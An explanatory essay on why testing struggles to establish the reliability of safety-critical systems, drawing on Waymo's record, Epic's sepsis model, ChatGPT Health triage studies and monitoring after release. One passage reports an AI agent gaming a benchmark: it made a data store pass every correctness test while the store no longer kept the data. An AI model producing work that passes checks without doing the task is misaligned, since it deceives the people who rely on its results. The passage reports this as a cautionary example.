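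Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference in injuries. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California now carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag, the same reduction as for injuries. A more serious limitation, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out motorways, so it is good evidence that these taxis injure fewer people on city streets, but it can't support a claim about driverless cars in general.

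### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is far harder to demonstrate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion flight hours without a failure, which the fleet in the earlier aviation example would need about 1,000 years to fly.

In the early 1990s, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined whether anything could shorten such a test. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

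One proposed shortcut is to find and fix bugs, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first bug fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target only after 23 bugs were removed. But finding the last of the 23 would alone take about 340,000 years, because later bugs cause failures so rarely.

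Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. At one run per second, the combined system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written, ran them on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

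Even a long test may not reveal that versions of a program fail together. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no shared failure, and a tester who then assumed the versions failed independently would think the system hundreds of times safer than it was.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If she starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, then after *T* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

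*T* / (*T* + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who claims a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a year of testing must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

These arguments apply to very low failure rates and to systems that act continuously, such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli accept that testing could reach their target in about 16 months for a system that takes one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Many tools that ration care or rate risk work at roughly this pace. The difficulty with these tools is knowing the right answer to each test case, which may take months to emerge for a domestic violence rating.

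Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to require developers to measure software reliability, because it isn't practical for every system. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk in systems where measurement is possible. The ambulance tool is one such system, since testing can readily show whether it meets a target of one miss in 1,000.

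### What engineers use besides testing

Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program meets its written specification for every possible input, but the specification itself may be unsafe. Proving that the 737 MAX's MCAS software met its specification would not have prevented either crash, because Boeing had specified that the software should act on data from a single sensor.

A second approach is to put a simple safeguard behind a complicated system. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that if the complicated system fails once in 10,000 uses, and there is a 1 percent chance that the safeguard contains any fault, the pair will fail at most about once in a million uses. A tester can measure the complicated system's failure rate in a few months. The chance of a fault in the safeguard is a judgement, but engineers can reasonably make it about a few lines of code. The ambulance service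 could add a rule that no call closes as a duplicate until the caller has confirmed a flat number. Engineers could check that rule completely, which they could never do for the tool that reads the notes.

Engineers usually combine such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe, with the support for each claim. Waymo uses one before it releases its software. Reviewers still have to look for weak assumptions, but a safety case makes them easier to find. Kalra and Paddock also recommend limited pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as results come in, because some uncertainty will remain when the first cars go on sale.

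### When past trials stop counting

The rule of three applies only if every trial tests the same system. If the vendor updates the ambulance tool each month, each version will handle at most about 600 arrests. A month without a miss shows only that the version misses fewer than one arrest in 200. The service can largely solve this by running each new version on the same 3,000 recordings, but it should withhold some of them from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the tool until it passed.

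A car company can't repeat 275 million miles of driving for each release. Waymo pools the results of successive versions and says that splitting them would weaken the statistics. If a company replaced its software every quarter and drove 50 million miles without a death each time, it could conclude only that the current version causes fewer than six deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. Miles driven with earlier versions still provide some evidence, because a change to route planning probably won't affect how the car brakes. But that is a judgement about the code that the earlier miles didn't test.

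The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but failures tend to cluster. If the tool works badly on poor telephone lines, it may miss no arrests for months and then several on the night of a storm. A test set can have the same problem. If the 3,000 recordings consist of 1,000 different emergencies, each recorded from three callers who say much the same thing, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

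### One correct answer is not consistency

Tests of AI models usually report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are right every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

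The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86 percent of the families on average. Models that differed little on single tries could differ much more on families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to reliability in ordinary work. Individual human volunteers also made mistakes, answering about 91 percent of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they would do so 16 times in a row.

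Failures also clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70 percent of families, but it passed 92.4 percent, largely because it kept failing the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right, which are the only ones where asking again can help.

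A second model would not always help either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they came from three competing companies and did well on the other three variants. Knight and Leveson found shared failures like this in separately written programs.

The ambulance service should therefore test each recorded arrest several times and in several wordings. A caller may say that her husband "isn't breathing right" or that "his breathing's gone funny", and the tool should flag both. These repeats measure consistency, but they don't count towards the 3,000 arrests.

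### Simulation and deliberately hard scenarios

A common and largely correct reply to this arithmetic is that most test miles are wasted. Nearly every mile is uneventful, so a company can learn faster by creating dangerous moments on purpose.

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. A simulator can run that encounter 3,000 times in a day, varying the speed, distance and light. If the car never hits the child, that is evidence that it fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, or less than once in 100 million miles. Getting the same evidence on the road would take about 300 million miles of driving. Testing the ambulance tool only on cardiac arrests saves effort in the same way.

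Engineers can also make many hazards more common at once and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If a hazard appears 1,000 times as often in the simulator as on real roads, each simulated crash involving it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Other programs search for the combination of conditions most likely to make the car fail. These programs are good at finding faults to fix, but engineers can't use the failures to estimate overall risk until they estimate how often those conditions occur.

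The estimate of how often a hazard occurs matters as much as the test. If children step in front of the car every 10,000 miles instead of every 100,000, the same failure-free test result is consistent with ten times as many deaths per mile. The simulated child also has to look and move enough like a real one for the car's sensors and software to respond as they would on the road.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would prevent many of the crashes people cause now. But a set of human crashes can't include errors that only software would make, such as blocking an ambulance while waiting for remote staff to answer.

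Every simulated scenario comes from a record or from someone's imagination. Simulation can measure the risk from those scenarios well, but it doesn't measure the risk from any others. Uber, for example, hadn't designed its car for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. A simulator built on the same assumption could have run for a billion miles without including such a pedestrian.

Real driving gives some idea of how much a simulator is missing. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Suppose a company sorts 500 near misses by type and finds 25 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is then about 25 in 500, or 5 percent. If the chance stays at 5 percent as the miles build up, the company's simulator is still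 missing many of the situations its cars will meet.

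## When real use differs from the test

A company that runs more trials learns more about the situations in its test, but very little about patients, users or ways of asking that the test left out. A system can therefore pass thousands of trials and still fail in its first week of use.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why software produced by AI agents can pass its tests and still fail in real use. A test checks a program against written requirements, under assumptions about the world it will run in. Passing can't show that the requirements capture what people want, as with the 737 MAX's MCAS software, or that the assumptions match the world. In one of the paper's examples, an agent was asked to speed up a data store and made it six times faster. The new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark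 used predictable values, so the program generated them again when asked, and repeating the same benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic, a US company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released a model that reads those records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

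Researchers usually measure a sepsis prediction model by the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. In 2021 a University of Michigan team reported 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 stays at its own hospital. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, although it raised an alert for 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

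One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model that learns from those orders can do well on past records without giving the doctor any new information.

The results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. The lowest score is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest is as good as Epic had reported. Testing another 100,000 patients at the hospitals where the model did well would only have made Epic more confident in a figure that didn't apply elsewhere.

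Epic released a second version in November 2022, which adjusts itself to each hospital's past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis higher | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
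| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases | 7 to 14 percent | 13 to 26 percent |

The second version was better at all four, but about three-quarters or more of its alarms were still false. The systems also needed very different settings. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

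The 60 percent figure excludes patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 percent of the cases at Michigan, and with them included, the alarm would have caught about 42 percent in advance. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alarm, but a hospital should know that it won't get an early warning for them.

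In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

### ChatGPT Health and the four-option question

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It gives health advice directly to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large test of the product in *Nature Medicine* the following month.

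The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results. They then presented each of the 60 versions in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance made it hard to get care. That gave 960 responses. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

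The result that drew most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-rated 51.6 percent of emergencies. That is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from four vignettes about two conditions:

| Condition | Responses | Under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 |

In one asthma case, the answer correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that breathing was failing, but then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All five errors on ketoacidosis came in the version with blood results, so the extra information didn't prevent them.

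Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health under-rated the urgency in none of its 128 responses. Adding those to the 64 would lower the under-rating rate from 52 percent to 17. Neither figure measures how often the product misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that the 16 variations had little effect on the answers, so the product hadn't really faced 960 separate tests. For emergencies, the number of separate tests is closer to four.

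The researchers also looked at a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The banner appeared in four of the 14 suicide vignettes, and in only one of the six in which the person had a method in mind.

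Fourteen vignettes are too few to establish Ramaswamy and colleagues' conclusion that the banner was less reliable for people at greater risk, though it may be true. If the banner had appeared in four of the 14 at random, there would have been about a 41 percent chance of it appearing in at most one of the six with a method. The effect of the laboratory results is much stronger evidence of a fault, because the person and the danger were the same in both versions.

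OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it keeps updating the model. Some of the reviewers had similarly objected that real patients don't write tidy summaries with reference ranges or ask for one of four letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that messier messages would probably make the advice worse, but they had no data from real use.

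### The same vignettes in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this objection. They ran the 60 original vignettes through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed the form of the question while keeping the medical facts the same. These are the results for the four emergency vignettes:

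| Form of the question | Form of the answer | Under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17 percent |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35 percent |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50 percent |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21 percent |

Letting the models answer in their own words made them look worse, the opposite of what OpenAI's reply would suggest. This is partly because of the scoring. Every answer that under-rated the urgency of a rewritten message did so by just one level. A typical answer told the person to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if a test was high or the symptoms returned. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges, two of the six models, scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours".

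In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. When three models had to answer with a letter, they mostly underrated the urgency of an asthma case, and one did so 25 times out of 25. When they could answer freely, all three recommended emergency care every time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first took this as evidence that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but they withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment.

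They also acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They did not test ChatGPT Health. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-rated one of the four emergency vignettes when they were presented without the variations.

The first study still shows that ChatGPT Health, when made to choose one option, could tell a person with a serious asthma attack to wait a day or two, but it no longer supports the claim that the product misses half of all emergencies. The replication is strong evidence that the format can triple a measured error rate, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. In every format, the six models under-rated the symptoms-only version of the asthma case most of the time, though a physician who checked some of the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only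 correct answer for that patient. The replication team tested the underlying models instead of the product, so its results have no bearing on the crisis banner.

A designer could avoid some of this confusion by testing the system in the form people will use and scoring each answer by what would happen to someone who followed it. The advice "Get seen today" is good enough for a patient who will reach a doctor within two hours, but not for one whose clinic has just closed.

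Tests on real patients' records are closer to practice but have their own problems. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2025 the notes on 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best model's agreement with the physicians was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, which is safer for each patient than underrating urgency but lengthens the queue for everyone. The comparison favours the physicians, because their own ratings served as the right answers and they could see the patients. The researchers also left out the 2 to 10 percent of each model's answers that were unusable, for instance because they named a clinic that didn't exist, but a live system would need a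 fallback for these.

### Advice that people have to ask for

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that triage is a conversation, and that a fair test would let the model ask questions. More than a third of the free-text answers in their experiment asked the patient a question. But a conversation also depends on the patient, who may leave out the symptom that matters or misunderstand the reply.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a medical scenario, imagined being in it at home, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet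 search or their own knowledge.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9 percent | Less than 34.5 percent |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3 percent | Less than 44.2 percent |

The models alone were only moderately accurate at triage, so when people used them, accuracy fell less on triage than on identifying conditions. People using the models chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

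The information went missing at two points. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, often because participants hadn't given the models all the relevant details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants then missed many of the correct suggestions. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of the suggestions were correct, and participants had to work out which to believe.

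Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored below 20 percent. When language models played the patients, they did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

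The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are far behind today's. Current models may get more of the details from people, but only another trial with ordinary people can show how much of the gap they have closed.

The ambulance service in the earlier example is partly protected from this problem because a trained call-taker asks the questions and types the notes. If the service offered the same sorting tool to the public as a phone app, most of the tool's test results would no longer apply.

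### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

A test can also fail to show whether a company has eliminated a hazard or only addressed it. Drivers in the United States must generally stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driverless taxi going around a stopped school bus. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry the next month.

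In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses record vehicles that pass illegally. By late November, the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. Five happened after the company changed its software to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the beginning and end of the school day until it could show that they would obey the law.

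In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles through a software update, but the cars kept passing stopped buses. When the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, there had been more than 20 such incidents in Austin.

This hazard was easy to foresee, since every American driver's handbook covers it. Waymo presumably also tested each change before sending it to the cars, so its tests must have differed in some way from what the cars met on the road. The violations injured nobody, so they don't count against Waymo when it compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous to a child getting off a bus.

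The cameras record violations but not correct stops, so the count alone can't give an error rate. But it was enough to show that the first fix had failed. The evidence came from the school district, which had no reason to assume that an update had worked. A company should treat a fix as a new claim and look for evidence from real use that it works, preferably from someone outside the team that wrote it.

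### Silent running and staged release

A deployer can run the system silently to discover many of these differences before anyone gets hurt. The software processes live cases, but staff work as before without seeing its output. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) describe this as a bridge between development and full use. *Evaluation and Monitoring* lists questions that a silent run can answer, such as how many alerts staff would face and whether the system does worse for some groups of patients.

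Suppose the ambulance service runs its sorting tool silently for four weeks, so that its markings have no effect on dispatch. At the rates assumed earlier, the tool would wrongly mark about 28 calls as duplicates. Those callers would still get an ambulance, and the service could study every mistake before releasing the tool.

Wong and colleagues report that when the four health systems switched to the new sepsis model, they kept the old one running silently. The two models could then be compared on the same patients, which is much fairer than comparing this year's patients with last year's.

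Silent running can't show how staff will react to the tool, including whether dispatchers will come to trust it too much, because they don't see its output. The service should therefore release the tool in stages, perhaps beginning with a tenth of its calls. The tool would then wrongly close a call about once every ten days instead of daily, and leave a dying patient without help about twice a year instead of 18 times, but evidence would also build up ten times more slowly. Two deaths a year would still be a reason to fix the tool first, so the service should make any repair that silent running has shown to be necessary before starting even a small release.

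Once a system is live, its effects make its errors harder to measure. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm will look false. If the ambulance tool wrongly closes the second call from a tower block, no crew goes to the ninth floor and nobody records a mistake. Of the 200 callers whose calls the tool closes each day, the service could ring back 20 at random. It would find a wrongly closed call about every ten days and learn the error rate without relying on complaints.

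The service also needs to monitor more than accuracy. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends tracking a model's statistical performance, patient outcomes, and whether clinicians use the model as intended. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests more measures for the monitoring the Act requires after release, including late diagnoses, changes in the incoming data, use outside the instructions, and how often physicians override the software.

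Patient outcomes can take too long to show that software is performing worse. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, proposes a separate monitor for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The monitor estimates how uncertain each finding is and warns the radiologist while they read the scan. This could reveal a decline within days, but the monitor may miss the same errors as the software, so a hospital should still check outcomes later.

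### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before release, the service should write in the decision register how many problems are too many. If it waits until problems appear, it will find reasons to carry on, because staff will be used to the tool, the contract will be paid for, and each mistake will seem to have its own explanation.

The ambulance service handles about 600 cardiac arrests a month, and its target is to miss no more than one in 1,000. A tool exactly on target would miss 0.6 a month on average. The table shows how three possible limits would work, assuming that misses occur independently:

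| Suspend the tool if it misses this many arrests in a month | Chance of suspending a tool that is on target | Chance of catching a tool that has become five times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 12 percent | 80 percent |
| 3 | 2 percent | 58 percent |

A limit of one would stop a good tool nearly every other month, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. A limit of three would leave a much worse tool running past the first month more than 40 percent of the time. Two is probably the best choice. It would suspend a good tool between one and two times a year, which is tolerable if call-takers can sort calls by hand for a few days. If they have lost that skill, suspending the tool is itself dangerous, and the service has to retrain them before it can rely on any of these limits.

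Some events should lead to suspension after a single case. The most obvious is when a dangerous error recurs after the designer has reported it fixed, because this shows that the designer misunderstood either the cause or the remedy. By that rule, the first violation in Austin after the software change would have been enough to justify suspension.

A suspension can cover only part of what a system does. The ambulance service could switch off duplicate marking and keep the urgency bands, just as the school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at certain hours rather than leave the city. A narrow suspension disrupts less, so managers are more likely to use it promptly. It is safe only if the designer has built the system so that staff can switch off one function without affecting the others.

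Someone also has to make the decision to suspend the tool. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for clinical AI that nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring and correcting. It proposes assigning those duties, along with investigating incidents and telling affected patients. The responsible person in the ambulance service's register should be able to suspend the tool without asking anyone, and should have a deputy on every shift. That person shouldn't be the manager who bought the tool or whose budget depends on it. The service can test the arrangement by phoning in an invented fault at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes to get the tool switched off.

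### Near misses and the decision register

Limits based on confirmed harm take effect late, so the service also needs reports of near misses. A call-taker who notices that the tool closed a second patient's call, and reopens it in time, has found a fault that could kill someone on a busier night. The report filed the evening before the Lion Air crash showed why the form needs specific questions, such as whether anyone overrode the tool, and why somebody has to read it the same day. Callers and patients should be able to file reports too.

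A lack of reports may mean that nothing is going wrong, or that staff have given up reporting. The random call-backs can help distinguish the two. If they reveal a wrongly closed call every ten days while staff report none, the reporting is not working.

Each serious near miss should reopen the relevant entry in the decision register, just as a change of use does. The entry should state the test conditions so that changes of use are easy to spot. For the ambulance tool, it might list recorded calls from this city, notes typed by trained call-takers, and a single urgency band as the answer. If the service moves the tool to another city, lets callers type for themselves, or replaces the band with written advice, the test evidence doesn't cover the new use. The decision then returns to the grade it had before testing until someone tests the tool again.

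### How much hospitals report about oversight after release

There is little published evidence that deployers take these steps. El Arab and colleagues searched four research databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after its development. They found 18, only some of which concerned monitoring in live use, mainly in radiology and in wealthy countries. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, an earlier review, found 39 sources on how to monitor such systems. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline among them contained little advice on what to measure. Stanford HAI writes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring.

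Hospitals may well do more than they publish. El Arab and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out hospitals' internal reports and vendors' records. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1 percent of US hospitals did some post-release monitoring in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for declining performance. The figure is only a rough guide, because it is second-hand and the same passage calls 47.4 percent a majority. If it is about right, some four in ten hospitals did no post-release monitoring.

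There is even less evidence about patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. For nearly all the others, a hospital can't look up how much harm to expect, so it will have to set its limit for suspension from its own silent run.
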